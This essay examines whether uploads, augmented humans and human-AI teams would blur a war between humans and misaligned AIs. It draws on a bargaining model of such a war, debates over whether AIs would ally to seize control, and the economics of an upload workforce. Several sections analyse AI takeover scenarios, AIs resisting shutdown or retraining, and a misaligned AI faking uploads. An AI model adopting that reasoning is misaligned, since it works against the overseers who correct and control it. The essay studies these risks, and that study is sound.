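# Uploads, augmented humans and human-AI teams: would they remove the line between humans and AIs?

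## Why would hybrids matter to a conflict between humans and AIs?

Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence describes a two-sided conflict between humans and misaligned AIs, systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend and would reject. The fear is that such systems, once capable enough, will permanently take control of resources and institutions away from people, perhaps violently.

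Hybrids would complicate a conflict between humans and AIs. The term covers uploads, which are working software copies of particular people's brains; augmented humans, who owe some of their mental ability to implants, drugs, or genetic selection or editing; and human-AI teams, in which people and AI systems produce one result together, whether as a pair or as a whole company. An upload has a human past but runs on a computer, and a company may have human owners while AIs do most of its work. If many hybrids existed when a conflict broke out, it is not obvious which side they would take, or that there would be only two sides.

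### Why many AIs might act as one side

Different companies build AIs for different purposes, so misaligned AIs would presumably have different goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, expects them to cooperate even so. A commenter quotes his reasoning in the discussion thread *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*. Yudkowsky thinks that in a world of humans and twenty superintelligences with different goals, the natural equilibrium is for the superintelligences to cooperate and leave humanity out, because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot join their agreements.

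AIs would not need to share goals to ally against humans, because human oversight stands in the way of each of them and each would gain if it ended. The central claim of *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* is that AIs at odds with one another would still do better, collectively, by conspiring against humanity.

The commenter who quotes Yudkowsky, evidently the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, grants that all the AIs but one might join with humans to defeat the odd one out, but says the winners would then have to decide whom to defeat next. He expects AIs to gain power quickly relative to humans, so a human ally would be worth less with every round, and having to avoid harming that ally's people would be a burden in a war. As a precedent, he cites the European colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still divided much of the world among themselves,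 often cutting their native allies out of the deal. He adds that rival AI factions might never arise, since copies of one underlying model could all have similar values.

### A model with two parties

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein analyses such a conflict with the bargaining model of war, a standard tool of political science. Two parties, A and B, dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability p. The war destroys a fraction d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. The expected value of war is therefore p(1 − d) for A and (1 − p)(1 − d) for B.

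If the chances are even and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each party. Each prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.4, so both gain from a deal in which A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, if A would win with probability p and war would destroy a fraction d of the pot, A's share can run from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the value of war to B and looks like a slip.) The width of this range is always d, the fraction that peace saves, which is why most conflicts do not end in war.

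Goldstein gives three reasons why AIs and humans might still fight. First, they may disagree about p, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there is no record of earlier wars of this kind. Second, the balance of power may be shifting. If humans expect AIs to become far stronger, they cannot trust the AIs to keep a bargain made today, and may prefer to attack early. Third, the two sides may lack focal points, the conspicuous limits at which each side in a war expects the other to stop, such as a coastline or the presumption against using nuclear weapons. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing theirs.

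The AI party in this model can be almost anything, including a single superintelligence, a swarm of identical agents, or a union, corporation or government of differing AIs. Goldstein holds that the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players. He also considers a civil war in which AIs and humans resemble two ethnic groups in one country. Hybrids matter because they affect who fights alongside whom, and p has no definite value until that is clear.

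Suppose hybrids would give whichever side they joined a 70% chance of winning, and that war would again destroy a fifth of the pot. If everyone agrees that the hybrids would join the humans, war is worth 0.56 to the humans and 0.24 to the AIs, which leaves 0.2 to bargain over. If instead each side believes the hybrids would join it, each wants at least 0.56. These demands add up to 1.12, more than the whole pot, so no division can meet them. Hybrids of uncertain loyalty could therefore make war more likely, even if both sides have counted the weapons correctly.

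### The objection that AIs are not a natural coalition

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that AIs would pool their power in a coalition against humans. Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, discusses Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI treat AIs as an out-group. Carlsmith takes Hanson to be mainly accusing them of arbitrary partiality. In a comment under the essay, dated 10 January 2024, Matthew Barnett argues that Hanson is also denying that AIs are all alike and would present a united front.

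Barnett compares AIs to smart people, who could in principle band together and defeat everyone else. They do not, partly because they do not see themselves as a group. Their motives are diverse, and most of them would gain little from such an alliance. If AIs are like this, Barnett argues, it is a mistake to treat many AIs, or even many copies of one model, as a single agent. Conspiring would also be dangerous, since every AI that hears of the plan might expose it. And an AI trained to catch other AIs in deception would have no strong reason to change sides, because it need not think of itself as "an AI" fighting "the humans". He expects future power struggles to divide along lines other than humans against AIs.

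Hanson's explanation of why such revolts are rare dates from a 1994 essay on uploads, which he quotes in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. Short people could perhaps kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't because they would then have to fear that blond people might be next, and because some of their best friends are tall. A group that is well integrated into society also learns early of any plan against it and can retaliate or propose another victim. Hanson observes that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture. He therefore advised keeping the peace with uploads by letting them live, work and trade among ordinary people.

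Hanson thinks a seizure of power is possible. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* he describes a revolution in which "a coalition of many AIs and their allies" takes other people's assets and most humans die. He argues that any coalition with a temporary majority of force might try this, with or without AI. In the same article he sorts the world by wealth into AIs, the owners of AIs and of what AIs need to run, and everyone else. As AI grows more valuable, the first two groups gain relative to the third. The line between sides in a conflict could fall between those two groups and everyone else, and some humans would then have the same interests as the AIs.

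The comparison with smart people shows that sharing a trait does not by itself give a group a common cause. But misaligned AIs would have a common grievance that smart people lack, because humans could switch them off or retrain them. Goldstein says compromise over an off-switch would be unusually hard, since an AI that accepts one gives up power. Nick K., replying to Barnett, makes the related criticism that the argument assumes many of the AIs are robustly aligned. Without that assumption, the AIs might still fail to unite, but the result might look much the same to humans.

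Integration is the other weak point. Kokotajlo, if the thread's long replies are his, tests it with an invented history. European explorers reach the island of Atlantis in 1500 and find an empire with the technology of ancient Greece, protected by cliffs no army can scale. The Atlanteans let Europeans in as slaves, servants and craftsmen, but forbid themselves to learn European languages or ideas. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run the whole economy. He finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge, even though the change was gradual and happened on their terms.

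This story depends mostly on the ban on learning, which stands for the expectation that humans will be unable to keep up with AIs however hard they try. Hybrids put that expectation in doubt. An Atlantean who mastered European science could build the weapons and read the contracts, though she might not do so for Atlantis.

### Three kinds of hybrid

An upload would be the closest thing to an AI with a human past. If a company ran a copy of an engineer's brain on its servers, the copy would remember her childhood and her friends. It could also think faster than she does or run as a thousand copies, and whoever controlled the hardware could pause it. No such copy of a person exists yet. Hanson, who wrote a book about an economy made up of uploads, which he calls "ems", regards them as far more human than other kinds of AI. But an upload would also face the danger of being switched off, as every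 AI does, so it would have something in common with both humans and AIs.

Augmented humans are still biological humans, because their minds run on living brains. Routes to augmentation include genetic engineering and brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers a generation of genetically engineered people who are smarter than everyone else. He expects them largely to work within existing institutions instead of overthrowing them, and he expects the same of AIs. This extends the smart-people argument to people whose visible difference in origin might give them the group identity that smart people lack.

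In a software firm run by a human-AI team, AI agents might write and test the code while forty employees choose the projects, sign the contracts and take legal responsibility. Customers and rivals would deal with the firm as a single organization. In a conflict between humans and AIs, the firm could not easily split along those lines, because neither group could do its work alone. This is true only as long as the employees contribute something the agents cannot.

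### The argument in four steps

People who think hybrids would dissolve the two-sides picture need something like the following argument.

1. Hybrids exist at the time when AIs become able to challenge human control.
2. Hybrids hold real power at that time.
3. Hybrids do not sort neatly onto the human side or the AI side.
4. So the conflict does not run between humans and AIs.

Step 1 depends on timing. Human-AI teams already exist, but uploads and strong augmentation might arrive only after the contest is over, so the first question is how close they are.

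The question of power in step 2 is harder to judge than the question of existence. It depends on what would happen to biological humans in an economy of uploads, whether human-AI teams would keep needing their human members, and what keeps humans inside organisations that AIs largely run. Humans who sit on a firm's board have no power there if the board approves whatever its AIs propose.

Step 3 is about loyalty. Uploads might side with the people they remember being or with the other minds on the servers. A person joined to an AI might no longer act for themselves, in which case the hybrid would clearly be on the AI's side. Augmented and unaugmented people might become opposing camps. All of this assumes some account of what puts a being on the human side. Competing accounts are based on descent, values, or substrate (the physical material a mind runs on).

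Steps 1 to 3 could all be true and step 4 still false, because the inference also assumes that a population that does not divide neatly into groups will not divide neatly into sides in a conflict. The best available evidence on that assumption is what happened in the past to groups placed between two others. Step 4 could also be true without being reassuring. The line between humans and AIs might disappear because hybrids and AIs had merged into one society, with unaugmented humans isolated outside it.

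### Vague categories and sharp conflicts

The missing premise seems doubtful, because a conflict over a vague category can still be sharp. People become adults gradually, but a conscription law applies to everyone past a certain birthday. Armies also have rules for unclear cases. Under the Third Geneva Convention, a captured fighter of doubtful status has the protections of a prisoner of war until a tribunal decides. Officials can apply that rule without knowing what the person really is.

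Thomas Schelling, the strategy theorist whose account of focal points Goldstein follows, thought that the lines that matter in war are "somewhat arbitrary" but must be recognisable. The water's edge around an island makes a good boundary because movement anywhere else is a matter of degree. A frightened government could easily find a similar line among hybrids. It might rule that any mind on a living brain counts as human and any mind on a chip does not. That rule would group the uploaded engineer with the AIs and a woman with an implant with the humans, however alike the two were otherwise. A rule based on descent would count both as human.

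Both sides also have a reason to want a line that everyone can see. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4; if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. A side that fights a limited war against an enemy who fights a total one gets nothing, while the enemy gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other (0.4 rather than 0.3 against limited war, 0.1 rather than 0 against total war), so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A shared marker of whom to spare would help to settle those expectations. Goldstein recommends increasing the points of similarity between AIs and humans for this reason, and hybrids might supply some. But they might equally make existing markers less reliable, if neither side could tell an uploaded civilian from an enemy program.

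A rule of this kind cannot make hybrids serve the side it assigns them to. The uploaded engineer, classed with the AIs, might still pass their plans to her family, and the software firm, classed as human, might go on running agents that work for the AI side. Unclear definitions would blur the sides in an actual conflict only if enough hybrids helped the side they weren't assigned to, and that takes both the power of step 2 and the mixed loyalties of step 3.

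## How close are uploads, brain implants and other augmentation?

Human-AI teams already exist, but other hybrids are much less certain to exist by the time AIs can challenge human control. Nobody has yet made a faithful software copy of any animal's brain, even a worm's. Brain implants work, but only dozens of people have the newest ones, and those people are paralysed. Parents can choose among embryos today, but the resulting children will not be adults for almost two decades.

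### What it takes to make an upload

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail. An upload would have to be an emulation. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

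To make an upload, researchers would record a living brain's activity, map its wiring, and then build a model that they could run and check against the original. The mapping destroys the brain, because technicians preserve it chemically after death and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick.

Researchers mostly record brain activity with calcium imaging, in which they engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This method captures about 80% of the brain in transparent zebrafish larvae and about half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. No method has captured more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, the share Zanichelli and colleagues require to call a brain "whole". Zebrafish films also typically have only about one frame a second, while the fastest neurons work about a hundred times faster. A newer technique that detects voltage has passed 200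 frames a second, but only in a single fish and for a quarter to a third of its brain.

Researchers have recorded the activity of at most about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain. Human recordings come from patients and cover tiny regions. Physical limits make it unlikely that anyone will record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron in the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to study small animals to learn how the structure of a nervous system determines its behaviour, and then to infer the behaviour of larger brains mainly from maps of their structure. Uploading a person depends heavily on this inference, and nobody has shown that it works.

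Researchers can take as long as they like to map preserved tissue, so mapping does not have the same limit. The first worm connectome (a complete wiring diagram), published in 1986, took 15 years and cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. AI software now does much of the tracing, and recent zebrafish projects have cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human brain of 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. These figures are probably too low for now, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than fish neurons. The images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The best compression methods shrink such data by up to 128 times, which would leave about 20 exabytes, or 20 million one-terabyte drives.

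Even a perfect wiring diagram leaves out most of the brain's chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment on 23,433 pairs of worm neurons, in which researchers activated one neuron with light and watched for a response in the other. Signals often travelled differently than predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, so a generic worm map would not be a copy of any particular worm, whereas an upload has to be a copy of a particular person.

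The worm is also the best test of how much a wiring map helps modellers, who have had the worm's for forty years. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, can simulate basic locomotion. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces its zigzag path towards a chemical. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and predicted the worms' brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

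Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. One modern chip is fast enough to simulate a simplified mouse brain, but it has less than a third of the memory needed. Researchers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of chips, but with simplified neurons and wiring that wasn't copied from a real person. The table shows where things stood in late 2025.

| Organism | Neurons | Recorded at once | Wiring map | Models |
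|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About half | About ten complete maps | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Holding position in moving water |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Tens of thousands | Complete adult maps | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex |
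| Human | About 86 billion | Tiny regions, in patients | 1 mm³, under a millionth of the brain | Tests of scale only |

### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly and released a video of a virtual fly. According to Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the emulated brain's own circuits drove several behaviours. If so, uploading would have advanced much faster than expected. The forum post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* says many fly neuroscientists had thought this was probably decades away.

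Eon had joined three existing pieces: a model of the fly's body, a fly connectome and part of the fly's visual system. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company connected them with deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network by trial and error until it produces the desired behaviour. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, objected that any random network might walk if attached to the body this way. Some press coverage gave the opposite impression, such as Barrientos's *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, which said that the fly moved "without AI training".

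Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered Eon with a deliberately absurd model. Her team connected a simulated worm brain to the virtual body of a fly. They kept the worm network fixed and trained extra layers to translate its activity into leg movements. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Brunton argued that lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that the brain inside a model is a faithful copy.

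The peer reviewers of *The digital sphinx*, the paper on this experiment, agreed with the warning but found the test incomplete. One wanted the team to replace the worm network with a random one, to see whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their circuits might supply a useful rhythm for walking. The third asked how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if they had not built it to be meaningless. That question matters for human uploads, because their makers would not know in advance whether the model was meaningless.

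Even people close to Eon did not defend the word "uploaded". Philip Shiu, its head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, told The Transmitter that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised Eon privately, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

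Few people put dates on human uploads. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect an earlier step, a complete map of the mouse brain, to take another 10 to 15 years, which would be between 2036 and 2041 counting from 2026. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, and a map is only part of an emulation. AInauten, a news digest and a weak source, reports that Eon has promised to emulate a mouse brain within two years. After Eon's work on the fly, a video alone would not be enough to support that promise.

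### Brain implants

The brain-computer interfaces now in trials are mostly for people who cannot move their hands or speak. Electrodes pick up brain activity as the person tries to move, and software translates it into a cursor movement, a letter or a command to a machine.

On 13 March 2026, China approved the first implantable brain-computer interface (BCI) for medical use, a device called NEO from the Shanghai company Neuracle. Surgeons place its eight electrodes outside the membrane that surrounds the brain, and the signals control an air-driven glove. According to Qubit's *Kína engedélyezte a világ első, bénulás kezelésére alkalmas agyi implantátum klinikai használatát* (2026), 32 people had received NEO by then, and all could use the glove to grasp objects they could not grasp before. Avinash Singh, an outside researcher, thought the number of participants was still very low. *China's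 BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first commercial operation followed on 13 July. A second Shanghai company, NeuroXess, has entered a fast-track review with an implant that goes beneath the membrane, according to *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026).

Elon Musk's company Neuralink uses far more electrodes, over 1,000 according to Fortune (2024), on threads that a robot inserts into the brain. It had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. By November 2026 it had more than 30, and it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, the late-stage study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental. Two other companies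 want to avoid open brain surgery. Synchron reaches the brain through a blood vessel, and Merge Labs, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to do without electrodes in brain tissue.

Communication through brain implants has become faster, though not dramatically. In 2017, three patients in a Stanford study achieved between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. According to company figures reported in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several Neuralink users now reach the 8 to 10 bits per second of an able-bodied person with a mouse, one has exceeded it, and the top typing speed is 40 words a minute. In an academic trial by the BrainGate group, a participant with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface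 enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). That is 110 characters a minute, compared with the 90 that a BrainGate participant managed several years earlier by imagining handwriting.

Before the latest typing trials, researchers at Stanford had already used an implant to decode attempted speech at 62 words a minute, which is faster than the typing speeds in those trials. Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, advertises more than 200 bits per second in its *Clinical Study*, but this is an engineering benchmark of the device, and no patient has communicated at that speed. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the existing record by orders of magnitude in the coming years. Two years later, Neuralink's best published rates are about three times the best result of 2017.

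None of these trials has given a healthy person a new ability. The participants regained part of what paralysis had taken from them, and even a user who controls a cursor as well as someone with an ordinary mouse has gained no ability that a healthy hand lacks. Fortune describes Musk's aim as a device that would give "superpowers" to able-bodied people. But a faster link from brain to computer would mainly let people issue commands faster. To improve memory or reasoning, a device would probably also have to send useful information into the brain, which is harder than moving a cursor. Whether engineers can build such a link is a separate question from whether its user would still act for themselves.

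### Genetic selection and editing

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have their embryos tested, and some companies already sell predictions of intelligence. These predictions are based on polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Clinics then transfer the embryo with the highest score. The possible gain is limited because they can choose only among the couple's embryos.

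Suppose that a score explains a share v of the differences in IQ within a population. About half of the genetic variation in a population lies between siblings, and the highest of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. The best of ten embryos would then have an expected advantage over an average sibling of about

1.54 × 15 × √(v/2) points.

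The gain is about 3.7 points if v is 5%, and would be about 7.3 points if better scores raised v to 20%. Both figures are optimistic, because polygenic scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than between strangers, and some embryos do not survive transfer. A gain of a few points across a whole generation could matter to a society, but it would not create people whose minds were very different from their parents'.

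Editing embryos could in principle go further than selecting among them, since it is not limited to the variants the parents carry. The first known children from edited embryos, twins born in China in 2018, had changes to a single gene intended to protect them from HIV. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and nobody can safely edit so many in an embryo.

The delay is the same for both methods. An embryo that parents select in late 2026 becomes a baby in 2027 and an adult in 2045. If that person ever runs a laboratory or a ministry, it will probably be in the 2060s or later. Drugs work at once, but existing stimulants give healthy people small benefits at best.

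### How these dates compare with AI

AI forecasts mostly point to earlier years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They report that prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power, put it in the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, expect it within one to four years. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of this RAND study, under human direction and checking, so it is itself the product of a human-AI team.)

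An older survey of AI researchers, from 2023, gave later dates. Its median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 and to automate all labour by 2116. In the previous year's survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues warn that no one can yet check how accurate such forecasters are, because none of the forecast dates has arrived. Well-informed people also draw very different conclusions from the same data.

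Even if machines don't overtake people at everything until 2047, the date given by the survey, a child selected today would be only about twenty by then. A complete map of a mouse brain might exist by that time, but uploading a human would still require a map over a thousand times larger and a way to turn it into a working simulation. If the shorter forecasts are right, the only important hybrids would be human-AI teams.

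The 69-year gap between the survey's two medians leaves a little more time for uploads and better implants. Researchers might build them if AIs could do every job but took decades to replace the people in them. The gap is weak evidence, though, because changing the wording of a survey question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The gap would also disappear if capable AIs took control instead of waiting for employers to adopt them.

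### If hybrids come first

Uploads or genetically selected adults would arrive before powerful AI only if AI progress slowed down for decades or neuroscience sped up a great deal. Neuroscience could speed up to some extent. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could change the field. But more funding would not make genetically selected children grow up any faster.

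Hybrids would also spread at different speeds. Surgeons fit implants one patient at a time, and Neuralink took almost three years to go from its first participant to about thirty. Embryo selection adds one child per birth. Anyone with enough hardware could copy an upload, so a single success could become thousands of minds within days. The important date for implants and genetic selection is when large numbers of people have them, but for uploads it could be when the first one works, provided that computers able to run it are cheap.

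### If powerful AI comes first

The opposite order seems more likely, and in that case AI might make the other hybrids possible. AI software already traces neurons in connectomes, and a language model corrects the letters that BrainGate's system decodes. A much more capable AI might invent better ways to record brains, or discover how a brain's structure determines its behaviour. Uploads could then follow within years. But whoever controlled that AI would decide whose brains it scanned and who received the results. If a company or government controlled it, access might depend on money or political favour.

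If a misaligned AI had already taken control, it would decide whether hybrids could exist. It would have little reason to create minds that might resist it, and it could alter any it did create. Step 2 of the argument, that hybrids hold real power when AIs can challenge human control, would then fail even if uploads were technically possible.

Such an AI could also make convincing imitations of uploads. A model trained on a person's letters and recordings might persuade relatives that it was an upload, without any brain scan. Brunton's worm-driven fly suggests that such a fraud could be hard to detect from behaviour alone, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard tests among the field's main problems. Researchers would have the best chance of developing such tests if they worked on small animals before anyone had a commercial or political reason to fake a human.

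AI might also be able to help build uploads for some time before it could seize control. People could use that interval to make hybrids that no AI controlled, but they would need time to scan a brain and verify the copy, and would have to run it on hardware the AI could not reach. If AI progress were fast, the interval might be only a few years or less, and a child selected at its start would still be in primary school when it ended.

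## What happens to biological humans in an economy of uploads?

Robin Hanson has given the most detailed answer, first in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and then at greater length in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects that if uploads became cheap, biological humans would soon lose nearly all paid work. As a group they would still grow very rich, because they would own much of the capital the uploads worked with. Both works assume that uploads arrive before AI that can match people, and so far AI is well ahead. But much of the argument requires only that workers can be copied, so it applies to AIs too.

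Hanson describes what competition would produce if governments did little to prevent it. He doesn't claim to know that this will happen, and the interviewer Andy Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

### How copying lowers wages

In an example from 1994, Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have all her training and memories, but not her job, spouse or possessions, which she would keep. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn far more than that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

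Lenders would therefore finance new copies for as long as lawyers earned much more than copies cost. Each copy would add to the supply of lawyers and lower their wage, until it reached the minimum that any capable upload would accept. This would happen even if most uploads refused to be copied, because one willing upload with enough credit could fill the profession. Hanson expects that a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of a single person. If no upload had learned a trade, investors could pay to train one copy and then copy the trainee.

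In a comment on the blog Econlib, Bill Woolsey pointed out that prosperous people today don't have as many children as they can afford, and asked why uploads would multiply until they were poor. Part of Hanson's answer is that a copy can start work at once and repay whoever financed it, whereas a child costs its parents money for decades. He also argues that selection would make uploads who dislike being copied a shrinking share of the population, while those who value life even when it is hard and badly paid would become the majority. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people to scan.

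*The Age of Em* estimates that once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities.

Suppose an upload earns $100,000 a year and runs on hardware that costs $10,000 a year. The first copy produces a surplus of $90,000 to split with its lender. When the wage has fallen to $50,000, another copy still produces a surplus of $40,000. Copying remains worthwhile until the wage nears $10,000, or somewhere below $40,000 if the factor of four applies.

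An upload can live on $10,000. A human lawyer would have to accept about the same pay for the same work, but would need to buy food, housing and medical care with it. The gap in living costs would widen as computers became cheaper, because humans would need as much food as before. In 1994 Hanson thought janitors' jobs would be safer than programmers', because the first uploads would lack good bodies. In the mature upload economy his book describes, humans earn no wages.

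### Living on capital

Humans would start out owning all the land, shares, buildings and patents. Hanson's talk *The Age of Em* explains why these might gain value quickly. Factories can already make machines fast, but extra machines are of limited use without extra workers. If factories could also make the hardware that uploaded workers run on, labour and capital would grow together. Hanson estimates the whole economy could double every month.

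If a woman has $1,000 in assets when she loses her job, and they double every month, she has about $4.1 million after a year ($1,000 × 2¹²). A man who starts with no assets still has none after that year.

The woman becomes a millionaire only if someone else pays her living expenses for the year. If she spends $1,000 at the end of every month, she uses up that month's gain and finishes the year with the $1,000 she started with. In an economy that doubles monthly, anyone who owns one month's living expenses can live on them indefinitely, while anyone who owns less will run out. These calculations assume that food and land prices stay the same, which is far from certain if uploads want the land for something else.

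The growth estimate is the weakest part of the model. Hanson bases it partly on how fast a factory could reproduce its own equipment and partly on history. He estimates that the human economy doubled every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry, so another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to weeks. This historical pattern rests on two earlier jumps, and Hanson himself calls it a weak clue.

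His fellow economist Bryan Caplan, in a critique on Econlib (2016), objected that zoning laws, scarce resources and any task uploads do badly would each slow growth. He would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson replied that someone could have said the same before farming or industry began. Caplan answered that an economy that keeps doubling every month has to overcome bottlenecks at an accelerating pace.

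Humans without much property have a lot at stake in this dispute, because wages could collapse even if the boom didn't happen. At twice the industrial growth rate, about 9.4% a year, someone who spends $20,000 a year needs about $213,000 in capital to live on the returns. If assets doubled monthly, the same person would need about $1,700. Caplan's version offers a partial consolation, since if growth were slow because uploads did some tasks badly, humans would still have those tasks to do.

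Hanson says in the talk that people without assets, insurance or some sharing arrangement would starve, and that past societies have sometimes made such arrangements and sometimes not. Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* quotes a Reddit exchange in which he was asked where people would find the money to invest. He answered that they must buy assets while they still earn wages, because afterward it will be too late.

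ChrisA, a reader of Caplan's critique, argued that nobody could end up worse off, because people shut out of the upload economy could go on trading with one another as before. They could if they kept their farms and power stations, but anyone renting land would have to outbid an upload company for it.

### The hope that humans become retirees

Even humans with plenty of shares would depend on uploads to honour them. Hanson's "reasonable hope" is that humans would become the retirees of the new economy. Today's workers don't kill retired people and take their savings, partly because they are fond of some of them, and partly because doing so would endanger the courts, banks and contracts that workers also use. If uploads kept their savings in the same banks as humans, an upload that helped cancel a human's shares would make its own property less safe. Hanson therefore wants uploads and humans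 to share institutions.

Workers today also expect to grow old, but uploads would not expect to become human. Hanson admits the difference, but points out that uploads would have retirees too. He thinks a mind would become too inflexible to compete after perhaps a century of experience, and would then retire to slower, cheaper hardware. Those retirees would be vulnerable in much the same way as humans, and working uploads would expect to join them.

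This protects humans only if uploads can't treat retired humans and retired uploads differently. A law that cancelled only the claims of biological humans would leave retired uploads as secure as before. Nazi Germany did something similar when it confiscated the property of Jews while its courts went on enforcing other people's contracts. But the temptation to seize human wealth might weaken with time. Hanson expects total human wealth to rise fast but become a smaller share of all wealth, so uploads would gain relatively less by taking it.

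Caplan thinks it absurd to call biological humans marginalised in such an economy. He says they would be fabulously wealthy and "ultimately in charge", and that nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars. Replying to another reader of Caplan's critique, Hanson said that control isn't always easy and questioned how much stockholders really have over public companies. Shareholders today can at least sue their managers in courts staffed by other humans, but in an upload economy the managers, judges and police would probably all be uploads.

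### Caplan's calculation

Caplan's most serious objection is that fast uploads would live through many generations in a single human year, and each generation would have an opportunity to take what humans own. He calculates that even if each had only a 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

He doesn't show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. If each generation leaves humans alone with probability 0.995, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n generations expropriates them is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This reaches 40% when

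n = ln(0.6) / ln(0.995) ≈ 102.

At 25 to 30 years each, 102 generations would take about 2,500 to 3,100 years of upload experience. Hanson's typical upload runs only about a thousand times faster than a human, so it would experience about a thousand years in one calendar year. At that speed, the answer depends heavily on what counts as a generation.

| Length of an upload generation | Generations per human year | Chance of expropriation per human year |
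|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% |
| 100 years (a full career) | 10 | 5% |

The assumption that generations are independent matters even more. Suppose the 0.5% is the chance that uploads are a population that robs humans, and that this becomes clear in the first generation. Later generations would then add no risk, and the total would still be 0.5% after a year. Real uploads would fall between this case and full independence. The behaviour of successive generations would be correlated because they would share laws and many would be copies of the same few hundred people, but they would also face new crises, and their values might drift.

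Caplan invented the 0.5%, so the 40% can't be a forecast. But the calculation shows how reliable the protection would have to be. Keeping the yearly risk to 1% over 102 independent generations would require each generation to have no more than about a one in 10,000 chance of seizing human property.

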